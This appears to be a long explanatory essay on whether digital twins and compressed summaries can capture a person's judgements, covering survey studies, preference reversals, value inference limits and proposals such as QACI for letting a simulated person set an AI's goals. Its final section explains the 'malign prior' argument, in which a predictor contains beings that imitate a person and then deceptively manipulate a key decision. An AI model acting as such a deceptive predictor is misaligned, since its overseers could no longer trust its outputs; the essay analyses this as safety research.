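The 2.0 is the part that concerns Judith and farmland in particular. It might come from a promise to her father, for example.

To measure how well a twin predicts deviations, let *z*(*p*, *i*) be person *p*'s answer to item *i* on a scale from 0 to 100, *ẑ*(*p*, *i*) the twin's prediction, and *m*(*i*) the item mean. Ahn and colleagues define

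de-meaned *R*² = [corr(*z*(*p*, *i*) − *m*(*i*), *ẑ*(*p*, *i*) − *m*(*i*))]²

and calculate the correlation over all pairs of people and items. A program that gives everybody the same answer to a question gets no credit for being close to the average. For the farmers, de-meaned *R*² is 0.22², or about 5%. The measure is lenient in one respect, because a twin whose deviations were all exactly half the right size would still score 100%.

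Ahn and colleagues applied it to predictions from twins that other researchers had built, or twins that Ahn's team ran using released models. They also scored the *item-mean baseline*, which predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question.

| Dataset | Model | Twins' accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
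| Peng and colleagues' studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| A survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline is more accurate in every row, though it uses no information about the person. Each dataset defines accuracy slightly differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The comparison is unfair to the twins in one way, because the baseline needs real people's answers to the same question and they don't. It still shows that accuracy scores of this size aren't evidence that a twin captures anything specific to the person.

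The twins capture some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions in Peng's studies to pair each participant with someone else's twin, de-meaned *R*² fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04% in each of 10,000 shuffles.

Noise explains only part of the twins' low score, because people's deviations are mostly stable. Twin-2K-500 participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on the other, so any correlation between a person's two deviations comes from the stable signal. The correlation was 0.612, so stable signal makes up 61.2% of the variation. The rest is noise, which no predictor can explain, so 61.2% is the highest de-meaned *R*² that any twin could reach. The twins' 5.3% is about a twelfth of that. Even people's own earlier answers would score only about 37% (0.612²), because they contain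 noise too.

Of the 61.2 points, 6.4 are person signal and 54.8 are person-by-item signal. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, which is close to the most a single earlier answer can recover. After removing the person's general tendency, an answer has 54.8 points of signal and 37.5 points of noise, so the limit is 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5) ≈ 59%.

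Most earlier researchers had not checked for this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported using language models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six included an item-mean baseline. The latest version of Park and colleagues' study does report the score from always guessing the most common answer, and twins given interviews or surveys beat it by a wide margin. This result is the best evidence that a twin can do more than predict the average. However, it concerns General Social Survey questions, and the prompts for the survey-based twins included most of the person's other answers to the same survey.

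### More data, other models, more training

More detailed personas help only a little. Ahn and colleagues measured this in Peng and colleagues' studies, with GPT-4.1 always choosing its most likely answer. The de-meaned *R*² was 0.1% for a blank persona, 2.2% for demographics, 2.5% for a short summary of the person's record and 4.4% for the full record.

Peng and colleagues concluded that the summary, about a tenth as long as the full record, did about as well. But this depends on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. With no randomness, the full record was clearly better. At the default temperature, the summary was ahead, 3.7% to 3.1%. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the wider evidence on summaries as mixed. I think a summary can match the record because the model makes so little use of either.

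How researchers select and arrange data about a person may matter more than how much they have. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learns which of a person's earlier answers bear on each kind of question, and in which direction. Giving the small model GPT-5.4-nano this selection instead of the full transcript raised exact matches from 57.3% to 62.3% in one survey round and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. The system worked for new people and new products, but only within one task about prices.

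Changing the model made little difference in Peng and colleagues' studies. With the full record, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro all had a de-meaned *R*² between 2.2% and 3.4%. Centaur, which its developers trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, scored 0.2% with a summary. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes a separate test in which models estimated people's personality scores from text they had written. Most models' estimates stayed close to the population average, and GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

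*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new examples, here people's actual answers. Fine-tuning made the twins' answers more varied without making them more accurate about individuals. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, and the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variation in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced the same figure from 5.7 to 0.5.

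A fine-tuned model may also learn the training questions rather than the people. One version of the Qwen model in the table's last row reached 7.6% on the 170 studies in its training data and 0.7% on 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, reached 1.8% on the new ones.

Park and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Agreement rose to 75.2%, compared with 72.8% for their best prompted twins. Ahn and colleagues used the same kind of data with a simpler method, fitting a ridge regression to the records behind the personas and other people's answers to each question. Its de-meaned *R*² was 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the twins, and 9.0% in Peng's studies, compared with 4.4%. The records must therefore contain more information about people than the twins use, but extracting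 it took hundreds of other people's answers to the same question, and Judith's brother has no such answers about the lower field.

### A German panel with higher scores

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues found. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, using up to 766 of each person's answers. They tested three open-weight models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, in 60 configurations. The twins predicted 183 held-back answers. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest average correlation, 0.590, about three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies.

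The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Only seven of the 183 dealt with attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics such as migration, housing, work and income, where one fact often implies another. If a model is told that someone rents a flat and moved to Germany in 2015, it can work out many other answers without any insight into how that person thinks. The held-back questions were also picked at random from the same questionnaire, so the prompt often included answers to closely related questions.

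Personal data made a larger difference here than in Peng's studies. In one configuration of Qwen 3, accuracy was about 65% with a blank persona, 70.6% with basic demographics and 76.2% with the whole record. The correlation rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with the whole record. All three models were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a narrative summary. The researchers also tried starting with the questions whose answers varied most between people, on the theory that these reveal more about each person, but the twins did no better than when questions were added in random order.

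### Where the twins have an advantage

The twins do best on questions about policy. On the ten questions in Twin-2K-500 about whether participants supported particular policies, the twins recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7. In the American election survey, even the old GPT-3's answers explained 21% of the variation in people's ideology and 19% in their party, but almost none in their patriotism. A persona that lists someone's political views gives a model a lot of relevant information for such questions. However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than usual on political outcomes, so the advantage may not extend far beyond questions about whether someone supports a policy.

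Twins also need no training data for a new question. Peng and colleagues compared them with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that must learn each question from people who have already answered it. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlations and about 75 to match their accuracy. A researcher who can't question 180 people might reasonably prefer the twins. Even with 650 participants to learn from, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29, so part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict from such records by any method.

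In the same studies, the twins' average answer missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from estimating the average by asking ten people.

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the best available. The newest model that Ahn and colleagues scored was Gemini 3 Pro. Park and colleagues' more recent tests with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that better models may reduce some distortions. Given the same interviews and surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 corrected more of the bias in average answers than the older GPT-4o did, but it was still hyper-rational in the money games. Peng and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could rerun their 19 studies with the latest models to see how much has changed.

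If Judith had once answered the same question herself, her brother could use that answer to make a better prediction than any of these twins could. She never did, because nobody had made an offer, so a twin would have to infer her answer from what she said about other things.

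## A summary of someone's judgements and the judgement they would make

A digital twin's answer about the field comes from a description of Judith that is far less detailed than Judith herself. Most prediction methods that need few resources also work this way. A *compressed representation* of someone's judgements is any such description that other people use to work out what that person would judge in new cases. It might be a list of principles ("never sell land"), a persona, or a *scoring function*, which adds up points for the features of each option. The alternative is to ask the person, or a working copy of her, about the new case.

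### A rule that fits nine decisions

Suppose Judith also lets out an old barn. Nine people have applied for it over the years, and her brother has noted the monthly rent each one offered, the length of the let and what Judith decided. She accepted five and refused four. He finds a rule that fits all nine decisions: she accepts if the rent is at least £300 and the let is no longer than a year.

A tenth applicant offers £450 a month for six months. Judith should accept according to the rule, but she refuses because the applicant is a landlord who evicted a friend of hers last winter, and her brother's notes don't record anything of that kind.

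An extra column would not have saved him. Suppose he had used a scoring function:

score = *a* × rent − *b* × months + *c* × eviction

Here "eviction" is 1 if the applicant has evicted a friend of Judith's and 0 otherwise. It was 0 for all nine earlier applicants, so every value of *c* fits the nine decisions equally well. He could learn that *c* is negative only by watching Judith deal with someone like the landlord. The perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, since he picked £300 and one year after seeing her decisions.

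Judith hears the landlord's name, remembers her friend, and may ask a question that never occurred to her brother, rather than apply the rule. A persona has a better chance than the rule of responding as she would, because a language model that reads about the eviction might well make the connection. But somebody has to include the eviction in the persona, and it had nothing to do with the barn until the landlord applied.

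Reasons would have helped more than extra decisions of the same kind. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises models of people's preferences for recording what someone chose but not why. If the notes had included a remark such as "I won't have anyone in the yard I can't trust", her brother might have got the tenth case right.

### Three targets

"Judith's judgement" about the field could mean any of these:

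- Her *answer on one occasion* is what she would say if someone put the offer to her at ten tomorrow morning, in particular words.
- Her *stable disposition* is how likely she is to give each answer across ordinary occasions.
- Her *reflective judgement* is what she would conclude after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through.

The three can conflict. Judith might agree to sell if she were tired and her brother were pleading with her over the telephone. On most other days she would refuse. If she learned from her father's papers that he had been planning to sell the field himself, she might decide that her promise to him no longer mattered and sell with a clear conscience. A summary could be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

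Researchers often treat the three targets as one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews papers on fitting AI systems to human values and finds that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values and 53% treat values as static. The three targets would be the same if values never changed and every choice expressed them.

### How the question shapes the answer

Judith's brother could ask a copy of her whether it would take £60,000 for the field, or ask for the lowest price it would accept. If she had a settled valuation, the two answers would agree. Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suggest that the answers would often disagree.

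Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes one that the pair ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average both win the same amount:

(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips,  (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

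Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. So knowing which bet someone had chosen barely helped predict which one they would price higher.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result but, to their surprise, reproduced it. Later experimenters made the reversals disappear in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost heavily when they were inconsistent. Judith will sell the lower field at most once, so she won't have repeated trades to learn from.

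Slovic's explanation is that each way of asking draws attention to different features. Naming a price makes people think about amounts of money, while choosing makes them look for the most important difference. In a study of road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When others filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. Similarly, choosing between the field and a cheque might remind Judith of her promise, while naming a price might remind her of what land sells for.

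Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when the options are important, complex and unfamiliar. These preferences may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, then returned to where they had started, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A record of past decisions can therefore include preferences that existed only while the person was deciding.

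### The same question again

Moral judgements also vary on hard cases, though they might be steadier than prices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covered 52 people.

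People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the three hard ones. This measure makes people look more consistent than they are, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would still give their "usual" answer about 59% of the time. A person who picks one patient 86% of the time will give the same answer on any two occasions only 76% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never varied on any of the six pairs.

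Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a scoring function to each person:

log [*P*(choose A) / *P*(choose B)] = Σ *β*ⱼ (*A*ⱼ − *B*ⱼ)

*A*ⱼ and *B*ⱼ are the two patients' values on feature *j*, and *β*ⱼ is the weight the person gives it. On the hard pairs, people were less consistent when their own weights made the patients nearly equal. This makes such a summary harder to build, because a single answer is least reliable on the close calls, which reveal the most about how someone weighs one feature against another.

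The researchers also trained a separate model on each session, then compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This small gap isn't quite a fair measure of how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because each model in the second group learned from all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise. The researchers also generated answers from a fixed rule, applied with perfect consistency, and models trained on different sessions of those answers still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Much of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from fitting a model to so few answers.

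In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 participants rated six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They used a seven-point scale, from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", and rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 49% of ratings changed, by nearly two points, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

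Philosophers wouldn't mind these changes in judgement if people had made them after thinking again about the dilemmas. To check whether they had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round. Those who had changed sides once were more likely to change again, and fewer than a fifth of the changes came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds. Some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may take imaginary deaths less seriously than real ones.

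Rehren (2020) found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as changeable as their judgements of dilemmas. Asking people for their principles may therefore be no safer than asking for their verdicts on particular cases. If Judith's brother wrote down her principles on a Monday and asked her again on the Friday, he might get a somewhat different list.

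### Whether there is a fact to get right

Even if people make up preferences as they answer, there may still be a fact about what Judith would have said. Her brain, her memories and the wording of the question may make one answer far more likely than another. The experiments on betting cast doubt on a different idea, that she has one ranking which every fair method of asking would uncover.

Some questions about what Judith would say have no answer because they leave out the conditions. If she would sell for £60,000 when her brother asks but not when the neighbour does, the question of whether she would sell at that price has no answer until we specify who is asking.

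Even a complete question may not have a yes-or-no answer. On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, if Judith sells in some of the closest possible situations where someone asks her, but not in others, then it is false that she would sell and also false that she wouldn't. Robert Stalnaker held that "either she would sell or she wouldn't" is still true, though it may be indeterminate which. The dispute matters little for prediction, because both philosophers can accept that she has, say, an 80% chance of refusing, and a summary can be right or wrong about that number. Brains are sensitive enough to small disturbances that a probability may be the most anyone could know.

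A delegate has a harder task because it must answer yes or no. When Judith is about equally likely to say either, neither answer is distinctly hers, and a summary that always gives a verdict hides this. It would be more accurate for the summary to report that she is undecided and leave the decision to whatever rule she and her brother have agreed on.

### What she would want if she knew everything

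An average of Judith's ordinary answers can include the same mistake many times. The *full-information view* avoids this by basing what is good for a person on what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning without error. In a well-known version from 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his ordinary self to drink clear fluids, and according to Railton, that is what is good for him.

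David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single mind could be informed in the required way. To compare the lives open to her, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society has to offer. Someone who remembers city life can't experience Amish life as that person does. The person comparing lives could try each one in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel saw no reason to expect a single verdict from this, because the person would have judged things differently within each life, and the recovered memories wouldn't settle which of those outlooks to trust.

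Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed would also change who is judging. What a person can appreciate depends on her character, and someone able to imagine every possible life might be quite unlike her. If a fully informed Judith, having lived as a banker and a nun, found farming tedious, it is hard to see why the real Judith should defer to her.

Railton's version partly answers Rosati's point. The informed self says what she would want for her ordinary self, not what she wants for herself, so Lonnie's adviser can recommend clear fluids without being thirsty. In the same way, a bored and worldly Judith could still advise the farmer to keep farming. But the adviser's new character may also affect her advice.

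A more modest reply gives up on full information. To decide about one field, Judith needs her father's papers, the state of her brother's finances and perhaps a flood map, but she doesn't need to know what it is like to be a nun. Somebody with a working copy of her could present these facts to it in many different orders and see whether it kept reaching the same conclusion. If it did, that would be a reason to trust the conclusion, and if not, her reflective judgement on this question is unsettled. The method is less useful for large questions, such as what sort of life to lead, where the relevant facts have no obvious end. Proposals for long simulated reflection would have to answer these large questions.

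### Telling values from mistakes

Without a copy that can reflect, someone has to infer Judith's values from her behaviour, and then decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about this. They describe a person with three objects. The *policy* π lists what she does in every situation. The *reward function* *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The *planner* *p* turns values into behaviour, and contains all her reasoning and all her errors. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

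*p*(*R*) = π

The trouble is that any reward function can satisfy this equation with a suitable planner. Suppose Judith turns down a generous offer for the field. All these explanations fit:

1. She values the field and plans sensibly.
2. She values nothing, and her planner produces exactly this behaviour whatever her values are.
3. Her only value is to do whatever she in fact does, and she plans perfectly.
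4. She wants to be rid of the field, and her planner reliably picks the action that serves her values worst.

More observation can't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows everything she would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations that fit the same facts by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Take any pair that explains Judith's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into explanation 2 or 3. So for some small constant *c*,

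length(explanation 2 or 3) ≤ length(shortest explanation) + *c*

A preference for short programs therefore counts against these strange explanations by a few lines at most. The same is true of explanation 4, which is explanation 1 with two minus signs added, one in front of Judith's values and one in front of her planner. An AI that accepted it would work to get rid of everything she cares about.

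Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. This is open to doubt, because Judith's real values and reasoning might be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The strange explanations, which someone has to build from that behaviour, would then be longer, but only by a tiny margin that could depend on the choice of programming language.

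This is a problem for people who want Judith's reflective judgement, not for people who only want to predict her, and a copy of her brain doesn't automatically solve it. Armstrong (2020) discusses the problem more fully in *Learning human preferences*, and a companion post with the same main title considers an observer who can see a person's entire algorithm. A complete diagram of the algorithm's parts wouldn't label them as "beliefs" or "preferences", and many ways of assigning those labels would fit.

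### What ordinary assumptions cost

People make these distinctions about each other all the time, and often agree. If a man shouts at a vending machine, onlookers don't conclude that he values shouting at vending machines. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, and infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they couldn't have learned from observation alone. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let a machine start to understand novels and psychology papers, and learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, values and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that the examples don't generalise.

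In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested some assumptions on simulated agents. The agents moved around small grids in search of rewards, and many had a built-in flaw such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A program inferred the rewards from the agents' movements. The researchers then planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

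All versions of the program assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. One version also started from the assumption that agents are roughly rational, and it earned 86% of the maximum on average. The version without that starting point earned 3%, but it was better at predicting agents' moves on new grids. With perfectly rational agents, for example, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the other. So a model can predict behaviour well and still be almost useless as a guide to what the agent wants.

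Wrong assumptions also do harm. When agents chose with a certain amount of randomness, a program that assumed this randomness earned 91% of the maximum, while one that assumed perfect rationality earned less than 9%. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found mathematically that even a very mild error in the assumed link between values and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred values.

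When the subject is a real person, another problem is that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Judith refuses twice the market price because of a promise to a dead man. Her brother, who needs the money, may call that sentimentality and correct for it, though Judith would say she was keeping her word. Whoever chooses the assumptions decides whether her refusal counts as a mistake before the program processes any data.

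It would be better to ask Judith. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves formally that records, however long, may not determine what someone would want done, but notes that a direct and reliable statement of preference can settle the matter. Similarly, in the model in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), watching people's choices can't reveal a distortion in how they take in evidence, but well-chosen tests can. Even so, Judith's statement is also behaviour, and it settles what she values only for someone who assumes that she is sincere and knows her own mind, as most people would.

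### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose the brother overcomes these problems and builds a decent scoring function for Judith's values. Its errors matter much more if he uses it to search a hundred plans for the farm for the best one than if he uses it to estimate how much she would like a particular plan.

Suppose a plan's true value to Judith is *V* and its score is *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is the error. Assume that *V* and *E* are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical plan's score is then as likely to be too high as too low.

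If Judith ranked the plans herself by their true value, her favourite would be the largest of 100 draws from that distribution. Its expected value is

∫ *x* × 100 *φ*(*x*) *Φ*(*x*)⁹⁹ d*x* ≈ 2.51

where *φ* is the density of the normal distribution, *Φ*(*x*) is the probability that a draw falls below *x*, and the integral runs over all *x*. So she gets a plan about 2.5 standard deviations better than average.

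Her brother picks the plan with the highest score. The variances of *V* and *E* add, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 has an expected value of √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. The value and the error have identical distributions, so by symmetry each accounts, on average, for half of any given score:

expected value of the winner = 3.55 / 2 ≈ 1.77

He expects a plan worth 3.55 and gets one worth 1.77. The difference is error in the plan's score. The errors average zero across all the plans, but a plan is more likely to score highest if the scoring function has overrated it. The shortfall grows with the number of plans he searches.

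| Plans to choose from | Chosen by Judith's own ranking | Chosen by the summary | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.13 |

If the error has standard deviation *σ* instead of 1, the expected value is Judith's own figure divided by √(1 + *σ*²). An error with *σ* = 0.5 reduces 2.51 only to 2.24. But *σ* = 1 would understate the error of today's digital twins on the part of her values that is peculiar to her, because they recovered only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal.

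Judith's own ranking on a single day would also have an expected value below 2.51, because it would contain noise. If her ratings of the plans on two different days correlated at 0.66, as people's ratings of the sacrificial dilemmas did, its expected value would be √0.66 × 2.51 ≈ 2.0. That is still better than the summary, but by a much smaller margin.

The missing eviction column suggests a worse kind of error than errors that follow a bell curve. A scoring function that lacks a feature may be exactly right about most plans and badly wrong about a few. Suppose each plan has a 1% chance of being overrated by 10 standard deviations, and all other scores are perfect. The average squared error is the same as before (0.01 × 10² = 1). But among 100 plans there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and any such plan will almost certainly get the highest score. The expected value of the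 brother's choice falls to about 1.1. If he tested the scoring function on nine plans picked at random, he would most likely find no errors.

He can avoid most of this loss by using the scoring function only to make a shortlist. If he gives Judith the ten highest-scoring plans and she picks the one with the highest true value, the expected value in the bell-curve case rises from 1.77 to about 2.4. When the errors are rare and large, she recovers almost all of the lost value, because an overrated plan takes only one of the ten places and she can see what is wrong with it.

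## Proposals to let a simulated person set an AI's goals

A person can let someone else shortlist plans for a farm because they have time to look at ten plans themselves. A very powerful AI would search through far more plans than anyone could check, and if the summary of human values it was given contained a mistake, the damage might be permanent. Some researchers would therefore not give the AI a summary. They prefer indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what a particular person would conclude after long reflection.

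### A goal that nobody can compute

An exact definition can specify something that nobody will ever calculate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of these proposals, compares them to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count those primes, but their number is definite and mathematicians know a lot about it. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime.

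Christiano hoped that an AI could draw some conclusions about a person's considered judgement without being able to calculate it. If Judith's brother were told to do whatever she would decide about the farm after a year with her father's papers, he couldn't calculate her decision, but he could be sure she wouldn't want him to burn the house down. An AI with a goal of this kind could likewise infer that it shouldn't torture anyone, long before it knew in detail what it should do.

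Christiano wanted such a goal because time was short. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, he suggests that people who fear a catastrophe should focus on avoiding it and delegate the philosophy "to someone on a more relaxed schedule". *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply at the time, objected that he had formalised only the outsourcing, and that the simulated people would still have to do all the hard work. This is true, but he intended it. He claimed only that his goal was the first precise one to be "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He also warned that nobody should run an AI with it.

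### Christiano's construction

The 2012 proposal defines the AI's goal in four steps:

1. *Data.* Researchers collect detailed measurements *D* of one person's brain, for example from brain scans.
2. *Model.* They define *H* as the simplest program that accounts for *D*. In principle, someone could find it by trying every possible program in order of length.
3. *Environment.* They connect *H* to *T*, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. *T* is a mathematical object too, such as a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
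4. *Output.* *H* reflects for as long as it likes, using *T* for anything it wants to calculate, and finally enters a number, *U*. The AI's goal is to make *U* as large as possible.

Nobody runs any of this. The four steps only define *U*, and the AI has to reason about what it would be.

The definition of *U* already fixes its value, but the AI can still affect that value through the simulated person, who has an unlimited computer and can use it to simulate the outside world, including the AI. If the person likes what the AI does there, they enter a high number, so the AI can raise *U* by behaving in a way the person would approve of. This works only if the AI's method of making decisions treats the hypothetical person's number as depending on what the AI does.

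*U* would be undefined if *H* accidentally started a program on *T* that never finished, because *H* would wait forever and no number would come out. Christiano considered stopping any program after, say, a million years, but he also wanted *H* to be able to run calculations of any length, and no general method can tell a very long calculation from an endless one.

### A question on a computer

In the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, a new AI first generates a huge file of random characters, the "question", and sends it to a real person's computer. The person has a day to think about it and then saves another file, the "answer". The rest of the AI starts up only after this. Its goal depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a request to rate the AI's possible actions.

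The random file means nothing, but it is a good landmark. It is so long that the same characters are very unlikely to occur by chance anywhere else in the universe, so the AI can use it to work out where and when the person was sitting. Leake and Persson expressed this idea mathematically. Take a hypothesis about the universe, consisting of its physical laws and its starting state. Let *ω* be the state of that universe when the file *q* is on the computer. The AI considers pairs of functions *f* and *g* for which

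*f*(*ω*) = (*q*, *τ*),  *g*(*q*′, *τ*) = *ω*′

Here *f* separates the file from *τ*, the rest of the world, and *g* combines *τ* with a different file *q*′ of equal length. The result, *ω*′, is a world in which the person opens *q*′ instead. The laws of physics then determine the rest of that day, including the answer. The AI reads the answer as a mathematical function that gives each of its possible actions a score from 0 to 1. Because it is uncertain which universe it is in, it combines the scores from many hypotheses, for example by averaging them, and takes the action with the highest combined score.

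One day isn't long enough to decide what a powerful AI should do, but the person can also answer by asking for another round. In that round, the same person, on the same morning, opens a file containing notes from the previous round. The chain of days could continue for as long as the people in it thought necessary.

Christiano's construction fits *H*, its model of the person, to measurements of a brain, but many different minds may fit the same measurements. Leake and Persson's QACI instead simulates a universe that contains the person as a small part. The simulated person behaves correctly if the physics, the starting state and the location are all correct. This approach doesn't need brain scans, but the AI has to identify the right universe and find one computer in it.

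### Programs that aren't the person

Christiano described a serious weakness of this approach in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), a few months before he proposed his construction. The simplest program that predicts a person may be a description of the whole universe.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Describing the synaptic strengths in Judith's brain might take up to 500 trillion bits. Describing the laws of physics and the state of the early universe may take far fewer. It takes about another 268 bits to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe, and 59 more to pick out one second since the Big Bang. If the universe is deterministic, the program can then compute everything that happens and report what Judith does. The program must also specify which physical events count as Judith typing and, if physics involves real chance, how all the relevant chance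 events turned out. Even with these additions, the total could be far below 500 trillion bits.

A simulated universe might perfectly predict what Judith types in her actual life and still be useless as *H*, because it has no obvious place to add an imaginary computer. QACI handles this case better, since the function *g* specifies how to change the simulated world.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains a more disturbing possibility that Christiano had also raised. The *Solomonoff prior* is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It considers every program that might have produced the data and gives each a weight of

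2^(−length in bits)

A program 20 bits shorter than another therefore gets about a million times its weight, however long it takes to run. According to the "malign prior" argument, some of the most heavily weighted programs contain intelligent beings who want to manipulate the prediction:

1. Some very short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses that between 10 and 1,000 bytes could be enough.
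2. Some of those beings want to influence other universes, and realise that people elsewhere may use the Solomonoff prior for important decisions.
3. They simulate those people and display the results somewhere in their own universe. A program that simulates their universe and reads off the display then predicts the people's data correctly.
4. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the beings change the display.

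The prior can't penalise this program in advance for being deceptive, because the program has matched all the data so far and its text contains no instruction to deceive. The beings came up with the plan themselves. If such a program were *H*, it would behave like Judith until the data ran out, then enter whatever number the beings wanted.

These beings also have an advantage over honest programs, because they can ignore universes and decisions they don't care about. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight there by between a billion and a trillion, the same gain as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

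*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers several defences, using the example of predicting what someone will say after thinking in a sealed room for a year. One defence is a predictor that models itself as part of a universe and takes into account that someone is consulting it. But the beings could build so many imitation predictors that it would probably conclude it was one of them. Giving more weight to predictors whose decisions have large effects requires knowing in advance which parts of the universe matter. Another defence is to penalise slow programs, but a fast program might reason in general terms about what the beings would do, without simulating them in detail. A commenter doubts this, because the program would still have to work out which message the beings had chosen.

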